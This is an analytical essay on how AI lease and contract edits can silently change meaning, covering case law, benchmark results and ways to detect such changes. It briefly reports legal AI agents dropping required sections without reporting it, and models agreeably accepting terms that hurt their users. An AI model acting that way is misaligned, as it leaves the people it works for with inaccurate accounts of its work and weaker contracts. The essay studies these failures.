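The Sixth Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, applied these rules to an undisclosed change in *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson*. John Hand, a lawyer, lost his job with Dayton-Hudson in 1982, and the company offered him $38,000 to sign a release giving up any claims against it. Hand prepared a new release modeled on the company's draft but added an exception for "claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". The company's agent signed it at a meeting without noticing the change. Hand then sued the company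 on both grounds.

Hand admitted that he had meant to "turn the tables" on his former employer. The court held that his silence about the change was fraud, which excused the company's failure to read the new document. It approved a reformed release without the exception, and Hand lost his claims. One judge agreed with the result but doubted that Michigan law allowed the court to bind Hand to the company's version. That judge was sure only that the company could have canceled the release and recovered its money.

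Courts can disagree about whether to excuse someone for not reading a document, even when that person was lied to about what it said. In one case, an injured worker said he had signed a release because his employer told him it was a receipt for back wages. A jury awarded him $25,000, but the trial judge overrode the verdict, partly because the worker had been "guilty of supine negligence" in not reading the document. The U.S. Supreme Court eventually sided with the worker.

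Suppose an AI system's edit left the words "caused by the tenant" out of a signed lease, and nobody lied about the edit. Under the rules the Sixth Circuit described, the outcome would then depend on what each side knew.

| What happened | Likely result under those rules |
|---|---|
| The landlord deleted the words and hid the change | Fraud: a court can restore the words |
| Both sides thought the words were still there | Shared mistake: a court can restore the words |
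| The landlord saw the deletion, knew the tenant had missed it and kept quiet | A court can restore the words if the evidence is clear |
| The landlord thought the tenant was offering to drop the words, and accepted | Mistake by one side only: the tenant is probably bound |

The last case is a serious risk when the tenant's own AI system makes the edit. The tenant asks for a tidier lease, approves the result and sends it over. To the landlord, this looks like an offer of better terms. Courts are reluctant to rewrite a contract because of one side's mistake, since that could impose a deal the other side never accepted. Newer consumer rules might not help either. Section 7 of the *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, a summary of American law by legal experts, makes a term unenforceable if a business obtained it by deception, but the landlord here didn't deceive anyone.

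The tenant also needs proof. Michigan requires "clear and convincing" evidence that one side knew the document did not reflect the other's intention. In Hand's case, the company could produce its original draft and Hand had admitted his plan. A tenant would have some evidence of the original agreement if they had kept the baseline and the message asking only for a tidier version, but very little if they had kept only the signed lease.

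### Relying on other readers

Skipping the fine print can be sensible if somebody else checks it. In a 1979 model, Schwartz and Wilde showed that a minority of careful buyers could protect everyone. If enough of them refuse bad terms and the seller can't tell them apart from the rest, the seller does better by offering good terms to all.

The argument depends on how many people read the contract. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers and makes $20 from each, and a fairer term would cost it $1 per customer, or $1,000 in total. If only two customers read the contract and leave, the company loses $40, so it keeps the bad term. The fairer term would save the company money only if more than 50 customers, or 5%, would otherwise leave.

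Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation for software, using the estimated cost of providing maintenance and support. They found that a seller would do better to lose every customer who read the license than to offer maintenance and support as a term. This would probably be true even if 10 to 100 times as many people read the license.

Their result does not prove that software licenses are unfair, because sellers may also worry about their reputations. Shoppers seem to rely partly on this, since they were more likely to open the licenses of small companies and of products that looked suspicious, such as free software. But concern for reputation keeps sellers fair only if customers complain, and the experiments by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suggest that fine print discourages complaints.

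These protections are weaker still for a private draft. A careful reader of a software license can help strangers because everyone gets the same text. If an AI system drops four words from one tenant's lease, no other tenant has the same text and could catch the change. The only other reader may be the landlord, who benefits from the deletion. Deposit law may protect the tenant, but it won't restore every term the two negotiated.

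Researchers and other users may discover that a model tends to delete conditions, and the AI company, which has a reputation to protect, could then improve it. That would help future tenants, but it would not tell this tenant whether their own lease had lost a condition. Users who never discover a deletion also can't complain about it, so the company may hear much less about harmful edits than about ugly formatting.

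Even so, a tenant with nobody else to rely on may reasonably decide not to read closely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a draft contains an edit that will cost the tenant $1,500. A careful reading is worth $150 to a tenant who would catch every such edit and get it corrected, but only $15 to one who would catch one in ten. If the reading takes an hour, many people would skip it for $15. An hour spent reading the draft with a friend who had handled a few deposit disputes would be worth much more.

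## What the contract evidence implies for AI drafting

Bond lawyers left faulty wording in place for years, sometimes without knowing it was faulty. The argument for expecting the same in AI drafts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawyers and AI systems both adapt earlier text without fully knowing what the principal wants.
2. The principal does not check wording that looks standard.
3. A harmful change stays hidden until a dispute tests it.
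4. Unnoticed meaning shifts should therefore appear in AI drafts and persist.

Experiments on AI editing already show that shifts appear, so the contract record is more useful for judging whether they will persist.

### What the drafter knows about the deal

Choi and colleagues suggest that lawyers who start revising one part of a standard clause are tempted to tinker with the rest. AI agents that revise contracts can do something similar. *RCBSF* (2026) reports that when an agent did not have the exact text of the passage to fix, it often changed unrelated clauses that contained the same keywords.

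But AI models may understand ordinary deals better than this suggests. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that depended on it, and asked readers to pick the right outcome from four options. Lay readers were right 55% of the time and lawyers about 59%, while six AI models averaged 88%.

One contract required a tea company to pay for bottles that its supplier had produced based on a forecast. Most of the lawyers who got this wrong assumed that the company had to pay only if it had signed a purchase order, a sensible arrangement but not what the parties had agreed. When asked what price the supplier could charge, the models nearly always wrongly chose the price listed elsewhere in the document.

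Arbel and Hoffman then tested the models on 119 other contracts. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden term matched the usual market or legal default, but only 59.8% of the time when it didn't. Another AI model decided which terms were unusual, so the split is approximate. All six models were wrong about a license that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent.

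The first premise is therefore weak for ordinary terms and stronger for unusual ones. Suppose a tenant has persuaded a landlord to pay for every repair under $200, even if the tenant caused the damage. A model tidying the lease might take this for a mistake and "correct" it. Guessing a hidden term is harder than preserving a visible one, so the 59.8% figure is a poor measure of how often edits go wrong. It is still some evidence that the terms most at risk are the ones the principal had to bargain for.

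### Defects in clauses that look professional

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small commercial models draft 22 kinds of contract clause. A panel of three AI models graded 8,869 clauses, each by its worst defect, so good grammar could not make up for an unenforceable term. Only 24% were ready to use, and 23% were problematic or potentially unenforceable.

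The models did well on formal drafting and worse on allocating risk and complying with regulations. This is a problem for non-expert overseers, who can judge polish more easily than substance. One clause said disputes would be "resolved appropriately between the parties", which sounds reasonable but doesn't specify a court, a procedure or a governing law. Other clauses capped a company's liability without the usual exception for fraud.

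Consumer contracts had the most serious defects, and 27% of their clauses were problematic, compared with 22% in contracts between businesses and 19% in government contracts. A common fault was shifting too much risk onto the consumer.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to target 34 kinds of failure. No lawyers drafted the same clauses for comparison, and people reviewed only about a tenth of the results. One of the graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the models tested, though it had the highest share of serious defects.

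A second reader might catch such faults, but AI drafting often removes that reader. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes legal AI agents that dropped required sections without reporting the omission. In the paper's 1,251 baseline runs, the agent that wrote each draft was also the draft's only reviewer.

There is little direct evidence about people who draft contracts with AI and no lawyer. An older tool, the automatic privacy policy generator, gives some idea of the demand. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025) cites a study of nearly 50,000 app privacy policies that found generators had probably produced 20.1% of them. Such tools appeal to businesses that can't afford a lawyer, and these businesses may also struggle to judge the result.

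AI can also make a principal more watchful. Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complained that clients who use AI second-guess them more often. A client who uses AI to question a lawyer's advice may still accept the AI's wording without checking it.

### How AI systems compare with lawyers

Lawyers make mistakes too, so a defect in an AI draft doesn't show that a lawyer would have done better. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test of 13 AI tools and a group of experienced in-house lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. One task required a 10% penalty. Every AI tool copied the figure correctly, but one lawyer wrote 9%. In high-risk tasks, specialized legal tools gave explicit warnings in 83% of their outputs, while the lawyers gave none. The lawyers were better at interpreting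 what the client wanted and at combining information from several sources.

The results are less favorable to AI when the job is to change an existing contract. In February 2025, Vals AI published a comparison that included amending clauses and explaining tracked changes. When a task required several careful changes to one clause, the tools usually just inserted the standard text they had been given. In a later test called RedlineBench, the companies Crosby and micro1 had attorneys negotiate software contracts over four turns, then scored models on the issues the attorneys considered most important.

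| Test | Task | Lawyers' score | AI systems' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBenchmarks.ai, reported by LawNext | Write a reliable first draft | 56.7% | 44% to 73.3% |
| Vals AI | Amend clauses and explain changes | 79.7% | 65% or less |
| RedlineBench | Negotiate changes to a contract | Lawyers set the standard | 44.4% to 50.5% |

The tests used different models and scoring methods, so the rows are not directly comparable. The Vals AI tools are also nearly two years old. But RedlineBench tested much newer models, which still edited less precisely than the attorneys. The average attorney edit was 101 characters long, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518. A longer edit replaces more of the agreed text and gives the reader more to check.

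AI systems are also unreliable at catching mistakes before a contract is signed. *ContractScrub* tests how well models do the final check for errors such as wrong cross-references and misused definitions. Only one leading model found more than 60% of them, averaged across the types of error. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that its model for Japanese law was weakest at contract review and did worst on clauses tilted against the client, which are the ones a tenant would most want it to find.

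Some tests don't count the changes that matter here. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) has a category for edits that break the law. Changing "shall receive overtime pay" to "may" belongs in it, but weakening a promise to comply with employment law to "reasonable efforts" does not. The exclusion makes sense because the employer still has to obey the law, but the employee has lost a contractual promise. A model could score perfectly in this category without detecting that loss.

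### Whether a dispute has exposed an altered clause

Courts have caught many AI errors in lawyers' filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who found fictitious citations in three filings, barred the attorney from representing the plaintiffs, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Judges and opposing lawyers have reason to look up a citation, but nobody has a similar reason to test a deposit clause in a lease until the tenant moves out.

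There seems to be no publicly reported dispute over a contract clause that an AI system altered without its user noticing. This is only weak evidence that such alterations are rare. If AI systems revised 100,000 leases and left a harmful change in 10% of them, there would be 10,000 harmful changes. If 1% of those changes led to a lawsuit and 1% of the lawsuits produced a published ruling, there would be one ruling. Even that ruling might not mention AI, since the court would care what the lease said rather than what software wrote it.

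The Kingsland ordinances are probably the closest documented case, although they are local laws rather than contracts. People found their faults within months, partly because a water superintendent knew how the fee was supposed to work. An error can therefore be exposed without a dispute. The third premise holds only when no knowledgeable person reads the text and nobody compares it with a reliable baseline.

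### An afternoon instead of decades

A bond clause may pass through dozens of signed contracts over decades, and investors and occasionally courts deal with one version before a lawyer writes the next. A tenant's series of AI lease drafts may last only an afternoon, and it gets less testing because nobody lives under the first draft before the AI system produces the second.

The short chain is also much easier to repair. The tenant and the landlord can still say what they meant, and the agreed sentence may be a few screens up in the chat. A program can easily compare the two versions. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes software that checks a contract's clauses against a template to find what is missing and what is new.

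Most of the reasons faulty bond clauses survived don't apply before the lease is signed. The tenant has no investors who might charge extra for unusual wording, and no older contracts whose meaning a correction could put in doubt. So the contract evidence gives little reason to expect a known error to survive from draft to draft. It gives more reason to worry about errors still unknown at signing, because after that the landlord must agree to any correction. If the landlord reuses the lease for the next tenant, the altered clause also starts a new and much longer chain.

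### Training instead of fees

Clients pay their lawyers and may sue them, and a client's interests affect which errors get corrected. A model's habits come from its training and may not favor the person using it.

In RedlineBench, models had to accept or reject changes proposed by the other side. They accepted 80% to 99% of the changes that the attorneys would have accepted, but rejected only 6% to 50% of those that the attorneys would have rejected. In one scenario, the instructions described the deal as a must-win, which encouraged agreement, but the gap was also large in the other two scenarios.

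The cause could be training that rewards agreeableness, or the models may not have understood what was at stake. Either way, if a landlord proposes adding "as the landlord determines", a tenant's AI system may well accept the change.

### Errors that models share

Lawyers' accidental changes to bond clauses seem to have been mostly uncoordinated, but AI models often make similar mistakes. In Arbel and Hoffman's 119 contracts, all six models missed the same five terms, and on two of these they all chose the same wrong answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always failed together.

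Correlated errors make a second model less useful as a check. Suppose two models each get 13% of terms wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.7% of terms (0.13²). With a correlation of 0.54, both would be wrong on about 7.8%, more than four times as many.

A New York partner who habitually adds a pointless phrase affects that partner's clients, but a popular model that does the same could add it to millions of documents. If a court then gave the phrase an unexpected meaning, the ruling could affect all of those documents at once.

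A shared habit is easier to discover and fix than thousands of unrelated ones, though the fix only helps future drafts. An AI company could keep standard wording under review for everyone, as the research departments of large British law firms do. Choi and colleagues report that New York firms generally do such research on government bonds only when a client will pay for it.

### When generated text becomes source text

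People may save AI-drafted contracts as templates, and AI companies may train new models on them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to study what happens when generated text becomes the source for more text.

The model is a program that predicts each word from the few words before it. In the three-word version, it counts which words followed the previous two in a collection of texts. It then replaces some or all of the collection with text it has generated, counts again, and repeats.

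Rare words disappear by chance. If a word makes up a share *p* of the collection and the program generates *M* new words independently, the chance that the word is missing from the new text is:

(1 − p)ᴹ

A word that appears once in 100,000 words has about a 37% chance of being lost when the program replaces the whole collection. The program isn't biased against rare words, and a rare word's expected share stays the same from one round to the next. But a word that drops to zero can't come back, because the program only uses words it has counted. Riis calls this process *drift*, after the way rare genes vanish from small populations.

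Phrases are lost more easily than single words, because every word has to be kept in the right order. Riis ran the program for 12 rounds on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction.

| Share of the text replaced each round | Distinct words remaining | Distinct three-word sequences remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86% | 72% |
| 50% | 84% | 68% |
| 100% | 47% | 21% |

When the program has lost a phrase, it uses a shorter and more common one, which makes the prose more generic. Drift can also remove clutter. When Riis added spelling variants to Jane Austen's novels, the variants declined, but so did rare words that belonged there. Repeated copying of contracts might similarly remove both pointless jargon and useful exceptions.

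The outcome changes if somebody selects which texts to keep. Under what Riis calls *descriptive* selection, the collection takes in whatever the programs typically write. It eventually becomes "shallow", meaning that looking further back in a text no longer helps predict what comes next. *Normative* selection favors a quality such as correctness and can preserve patterns that span longer stretches of text.

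Leases depend on such patterns, since a definition on page 1 may control a deposit clause on page 9. Choosing a template because everyone uses it is close to descriptive selection, while choosing one because a housing lawyer has checked that its clauses work together is closer to normative selection.

Riis does not claim that modern language models behave exactly like this program, and some of its assumptions fit legal templates better than others.

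| Assumption | Fit with legal templates |
|---|---|
| New text comes from earlier text | Good: lawyers and AI systems both start from existing contracts |
| Rare wording is the easiest to lose | Plausible for unusual terms that few contracts contain |
| The program generates text a word at a time from a very short context | Poor: people copy whole clauses, and an AI system can see the entire template |
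| Lost wording cannot return | Poor: archives preserve old contracts, and governments went back to the oldest pari passu wording |
| Nobody adds wording from outside | Poor: lawyers write new clauses after court rulings and tinker with old ones |
| Rare wording has no tendency to decline on average | Doubtful: AI models lean toward conventional terms |

The tinkering helps explain why the pari passu clause split into several variants, even though drift alone would have reduced their number. AI drafting could reduce variety if models replace unusual terms with standard ones. Suppose 5% of leases contain a protection that a few tenants bargained for, and each generation of templates keeps it 90% of the time. The expected share would stay at 5% under drift alone, but with this bias it would fall to about 1.7% after ten generations (5% × 0.9¹⁰), and fewer tenants would come across the protection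 and think to ask for it.

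## Methods for detecting changes of meaning

A tenant who wants to know how an AI system changed a lease can use software to compare the new draft with the baseline. The software can compare the words, a numerical summary of the words, what follows from each version, or the terms each version sets. The tenant can also ask a language model whether the two versions mean the same thing. The first edit to the deposit clause is a good test for all these methods, because it deleted "caused by the tenant" and so let the landlord charge for a burst pipe.

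### Redlines

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, describes three steps for finding the changes that a redline displays. A program splits both versions of a document into units such as sentences, matches each unit with its counterpart in the other version, and looks for differences within each matched pair.

The last step often relies on the *longest common subsequence*, which is the longest list of words that appears in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Let L(i, j) be the length of that list for the first *i* words of one version and the first *j* words of the other. It is 0 if *i* or *j* is 0, and the program works out the rest from two rules:

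L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1, if word *i* and word *j* match

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1), if they don't

The redline leaves the words on the list unmarked and marks all others as deleted or inserted. The baseline deposit clause has 19 words. Draft 1 keeps 15 of them in the same order and adds none, so the redline shows one change, the deletion of "caused by the tenant".

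A correct redline shows every change of wording, however small. But as Lan and colleagues note, simple comparisons of this kind don't recognize paraphrase or moved text. If an editor moves a clause from page 2 to page 9, the tenant sees a deletion and an apparently unrelated insertion, and has to check whether the wording of the clause also changed.

A redline also does not show which changes matter. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. One revision of Anthropic's framework involved 61 commitments, of which five changed materially. The redline marked all five but did not make clear whether two of them had become stronger or weaker.

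A written summary of the changes is easier to read but can leave some of them out. The summaries that Anthropic published with that redline did not properly identify two of the five changes. Zhu also examined eight revisions that had only a written account. The accounts did not specifically identify 64% of the material changes, and they did not cover 30% even in general terms. They missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

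Language models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it by hand, so these percentages are approximate. They describe summaries written by companies, but a tenant who reads an AI system's account of its own edits could face the same problem.

### When the redline marks every line

Suppose the AI system rewrites the deposit clause completely: "Within 30 days the landlord has to give back the deposit, keeping only what it costs to fix damage." The longest common subsequence with the baseline is only five words long. For a faithful rewrite ending in "damage the tenant caused," it would be seven. Both redlines would mark almost all the text as changed, and the tenant would have to read the old and new clauses in full to find the difference.

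Researchers often measure how much of two texts a program can align as

2M / (L₁ + L₂)

where *M* is the number of matching words and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two texts. Draft 1 scores 2 × 15 / (19 + 15), or 0.88. In Kaliutau's rewrites of scientific passages, the median score for the text around the protected sentence was 0.19. A redline of two equally long versions would then mark about 81% of the words. The model had instructions to reword every other sentence, so ordinary edits should leave more of the text intact.

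Some changes are easy to find even in a full rewrite. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of software that predicts whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, describes a program that lists the numbers, equations and citations in each version and compares the lists. In a lease, this program would catch a deadline that went from 30 days to 45. It would complement systems such as the one in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), which handles proposed contract revisions but has trouble with increased budgets and changed milestone dates.

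The deposit edit would pass this check, since the only number in the clause is still 30. A draft that swapped the deposit and monthly rent amounts would also pass, because the list of numbers would be the same.

### Embedding similarity

Another method turns each version into an embedding and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold. Software developers already use such checks. Frias tested one that was supposed to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning. Its threshold was 0.60, but all 56 harmful edits in the test scored at least 0.83, so it caught none of them.

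A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because the harmful edits' scores overlapped with those of the 15 faithful rewrites, all of which the check also approved. Frias looked for the best threshold using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful edits caught and the share of harmless ones approved. No threshold scored above 0.58, and guessing scores 0.5. The check was worst at ranking edits that changed "must" to "should" or altered a quantity, either of which could be expensive in a lease.

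*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* gives an example of misleading similarity scores. Changing "funding may be available" to "funding may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. A check that flags scores below 0.97 would therefore catch the change of emphasis but miss the negation.

Nobody has published a score for the deposit edit, but it would almost certainly pass the check that Frias tested. That check performed close to chance on harmful edits, including deleted conditions.

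Better embeddings might help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large improvements on tests of negation after training a model on examples of negated and hedged sentences. But a fix that works on one set of documents may fail on another. Frias combined embedding similarity with word overlap and got a score of 0.75 on the sentences used to develop the test, but only 0.53 on sentences from a separate writing session.

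### Two-way entailment

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes paraphrases as texts that entail each other. For a contract, the equivalent question is whether anyone who obeys one version must also obey the other. A program that could answer this question reliably would automate the situation test.

After the burst pipe, a landlord who obeys the baseline returns $1,500. This also satisfies draft 1, which requires only $600. But a landlord who returns $600 obeys draft 1 and breaks the baseline. Draft 1 therefore follows from the baseline, but not the reverse.

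Like the situation test, an entailment check has to run in both directions. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) makes the same point about translating mathematical statements into formal language, where a check in only one direction misses translations that are either too strong or too weak, depending on the direction.

A program can check a whole contract for changes of meaning one term at a time. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* describes software that splits a template into key concepts and asks a language model whether the contract entails each one. This finds protections that are missing from the contract. To find additions, a program has to split up the contract instead and check each of its terms against the template.

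The model that makes the decisions is the weak point. Frias tested a small entailment model on the harmful edits and faithful rewrites. It scored 0.83 on one set of sentences and 0.53 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Entailment models can also be too strict. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short and long correct answers to 1,000 questions. One pair was "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The average entailment score across both directions was 0.291 out of 1, because the short answer doesn't entail the extra detail. This strictness is unhelpful when checking facts but often appropriate for a lease, where an added detail may create a new duty.

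A model's verdict may depend on how the software runs it. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested a model on confidentiality agreements in two set-ups. Switching from one to the other corrected its answer about information obtained from third parties in one contract, but made it wrong about a restriction on use in another. Changes like these can cancel out in an overall score, so two set-ups with the same score could still give a tenant different answers about the same lease, one of them wrong.

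### Parsing the document into terms

A program can also extract the terms of each version into a fixed set of fields and compare those.

| Field | Baseline | Draft 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Landlord | Landlord |
| Duty | Return the deposit | Return the deposit |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days |
| Permitted deduction | Cost of repairing damage | Cost of repairing damage |
| Condition for the deduction | The tenant caused the damage | None |

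The comparison shows one difference, and it would show the same one if the AI system had reworded the entire clause, which is the main advantage over a redline. Laban and colleagues scored documents this way for DELEGATE-52, their test of long editing chains.

The strictest form of parsing lets a program analyze a contract with formal logic. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes ContractCheck, a tool for agreements to buy companies under German law. The user assembles the contract from a library of text blocks, each with a logical formula attached. This leaves little room for misreading, but the method doesn't work on a lease already written in ordinary prose.

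A language model has to fill in the fields for ordinary prose, and it may do so incorrectly. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on extracting 41 types of clause from 510 commercial contracts. When a model correctly detected a clause, a strict AI judge still found errors in 65% to 74% of the extracted obligations and amounts, and in 29% to 35% of the dates. Of the errors, 62% to 71% concerned a clause's scope.

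The judge counted any lost exception as an error, and some of the models are fairly old, so these rates may be too pessimistic for a current system. But they suggest that the method is weakest on the kind of detail that the deposit edit changes. If the model leaves "caused by the tenant" out of its summary of the baseline, the two columns match and the edit goes undetected.

Errors in either version can also create false differences. Suppose a lease has 40 fields and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets a field right in both versions 81% of the time (0.9²), so about eight fields have an error in at least one version.

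A table of fields can also miss a change that none of its fields cover. The table above has no field for who decides the cost of repairs, so it would not show the words "as the landlord determines" in draft 3.

### A language model as judge

A language model can also read both versions and judge whether the meaning has changed. Unlike a redline, it can recognize a paraphrase, and it doesn't need a fixed set of fields. The danger is a *false approval*, in which the model judges the meaning to be the same when it isn't.

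In November 2026, Kaliutau tested whether rewording the surrounding text makes false approvals more likely. The test used 80 short passages, each with one planted change. Forty of the changes altered how certain or necessary something was, 29 altered a frequency or quantity (such as "some streams" to "all streams"), and 11 altered precision.

Four models judged each planted change in three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage was identical to the original. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The third used the same reworded passages and gave the judge a short checklist.

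| Judge | False approvals: planted change only | Reworded passage | Reworded passage with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Among passages with usable verdicts in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist cut them by 24 to 76 points. No judge approved a planted change when it appeared alone but rejected it in the reworded passage.

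Rewording the rest of a passage therefore made model judges, as well as redlines, less effective at catching a change of meaning, even though the altered sentence still appeared word for word. Sometimes the judge noticed the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek rejected a change from "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" when it was the only edit. When the rest of the passage was also different, DeepSeek called the same change a "minor" shift that did not alter the overall meaning.

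This may partly explain why the checklist worked. Under the ordinary instructions, the judge only had to decide whether a passage preserved the meaning of the original. The checklist required the judge to check qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causes, among other things, and to treat a change in certainty as unacceptable even if the gist was the same. Some judges may have needed a stricter standard more than a reminder to look carefully.

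The audit leaves several questions open. One curator selected the planted changes, and one model wrote all the reworded passages and also served as a judge. Most of the reworded passages Kaliutau reviewed had other possible shifts in meaning, so a judge with the checklist might have rejected some for those instead of the planted change. Thirty-six of the 960 planned verdicts were missing, but they could not have changed the direction of any effect. Stronger models might make fewer false approvals.

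Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist leads judges to reject a valid paraphrase, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have scored perfectly. The closest test used copies of the original that differed only in a heading. With the checklist, GLM wrongly rejected 8 of 77 such copies, compared with 4 of 78 without it, while the other three judges accepted them all.

None of the planted changes deleted a condition, so the result for the deposit edit is uncertain. The checklist's questions about qualifications and scope should at least direct a judge to the missing words.

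### How general measures compare with structured scores

Laban and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose measure could replace the specialized programs they had written to score documents in 52 fields. They took 9,851 pairs of original and edited documents and compared the programs' scores with those from eight other measures, including character-level similarity, embeddings and two model judges.

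GPT 5.4 agreed best with the programs, with a rank correlation of 0.63. But many of the pairs were easy, because the edited document was much shorter or longer than the original. On the roughly 4,600 pairs of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.47. Even the best measure therefore captured only about 22% of the variance (0.47 squared) in the structured scores on these harder pairs.

The measures that compared characters or words tended to penalize harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges tended to give damaged documents high scores. The second kind of error would be more dangerous for a tenant, because a high score gives them no reason to check the document further.

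Low agreement with the programs doesn't prove that GPT 5.4 was wrong each time. The programs may barely register a change from "may" to "will", so a judge that gave such a change more weight would agree with them less. GPT 5.4 also had to give a whole document a single score from 0 to 100, which is harder to do precisely than checking one clause for a missing condition.

Cost was another objection to GPT 5.4, at about $4 per 1,000 judgments, because the researchers had a very large number of documents to score. Someone with one lease would pay less than a cent per comparison.

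### Comparing each draft with two earlier versions

Every method needs an earlier version to compare with the new draft. Comparing each draft only with the previous one lets small changes add up. If successive drafts change "immediately" to "promptly", then "without undue delay", then "within a reasonable time", a lenient judge might pass each step but would probably flag the difference between the first version and the last.

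Comparing a draft only with the baseline can also miss changes. Suppose the tenant and landlord agree in draft 5 that the tenant will get a parking space for an extra $50 a month. In draft 12, the AI system accidentally deletes the parking space but keeps the higher rent. A comparison with the baseline shows the rent increase, which the tenant expects, but no change to parking, because the baseline didn't include a parking space. A comparison with draft 11 shows the deletion.

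Agreed changes also clutter a comparison with the baseline. After ten of them, each new redline shows all ten again, which makes an eleventh change that nobody requested harder to spot. The tenant could deal with this by updating the baseline only for the clauses they have knowingly agreed to change. Zhu warns that an auditor who works from the current text alone inherits every unannounced change as the new baseline. A tenant who replaces the whole baseline after each approval would do the same.

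Comparing each draft with both the baseline and the previous version takes little extra work. A chain of 20 drafts needs 39 comparisons instead of 20, because the two comparisons are the same for the first draft.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI system makes 200 edits to a tenant's lease, of which three matter. A checker catches 90% of the edits that matter and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it flags 2.7 of the three important edits and 19.7 of the 197 harmless ones. The tenant gets about seven false alarms for every true one, even though the checker classifies 90% of the edits correctly.

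| Harmless edits wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.7 | 2.7 | 12% |
| 5% | 9.9 | 2.7 | 22% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 58% |

The checker is still useful because reading 22 edits is much easier than reading 200. But a tenant who finds that the first ten flagged edits are harmless may stop reading. If the checker catches or misses each important edit independently, the chance that it catches all three is only 73% (0.9³).

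If a second checker is added and the tenant reads only the edits that both flag, false alarms fall to about 2, but the number of important edits caught falls to 2.4. If the tenant reads every edit that either one flags, the checkers catch nearly all of the important edits but raise about 37 false alarms. These figures assume that the checkers make independent errors, but two language models often make the same ones, so the second would help less than this.

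A checker's detection rate means little without its rate of false alarms. *Better Call CLAUSE* asked models whether contracts contained any discrepancies, using both original contracts and altered ones. On one set of commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92% of those with planted flaws, but only about 49% of the contracts it flagged had a planted flaw, and its overall accuracy was about 48%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts. Some of those may have had real flaws of their own, and newer models should do better.

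### Ranking changes by their consequences

If the tenant will read only a few edits, the software should show the important ones first. One way to find them is to look first at the kind of change. Zhu counts a change as material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what someone must disclose, or what follows from a result. All three edits to the deposit clause qualify, because draft 1 changes the scope of the deduction, draft 2 what starts the deadline, and draft 3 who decides the cost.

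The software could then estimate what each change might cost the tenant:

expected loss = chance that the situation arises × loss if it does

If there is a 10% chance of $900 in damage that the tenant didn't cause, the deposit edit has an expected loss of $90. Adding $25 to the late fee costs the tenant $15 on average if there is a 60% chance of one late payment. Deleting the tenant's right to leave if the home becomes unfit to live in might have a 1% chance of costing $6,000, or $60 on average.

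The ranking depends on accurate estimates, and the probability of a rare event is hard to estimate. If the software puts the chance of the home becoming unfit at 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $12 and the edit ranks below the late fee. A tenant may also care more about avoiding a $6,000 loss than the expected loss reflects.

Software could instead sort edits by their apparent purpose. Lan and colleagues describe schemes that separate grammar and formatting corrections from edits that add information, correct facts or simplify the text. A tenant could reasonably check the grammar corrections last. But an edit's purpose doesn't determine its effect, and a model might label deleting "caused by the tenant" as removing redundant words.

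Software that ranks edits one at a time can also miss how they combine. It would have to assess "as the landlord determines" together with the deletion in draft 1, even if several drafts separated them.

Software that ranks the importance of changes by what leases usually say might also put the loss of an unusual term near the bottom, even if the tenant had bargained hard for it.

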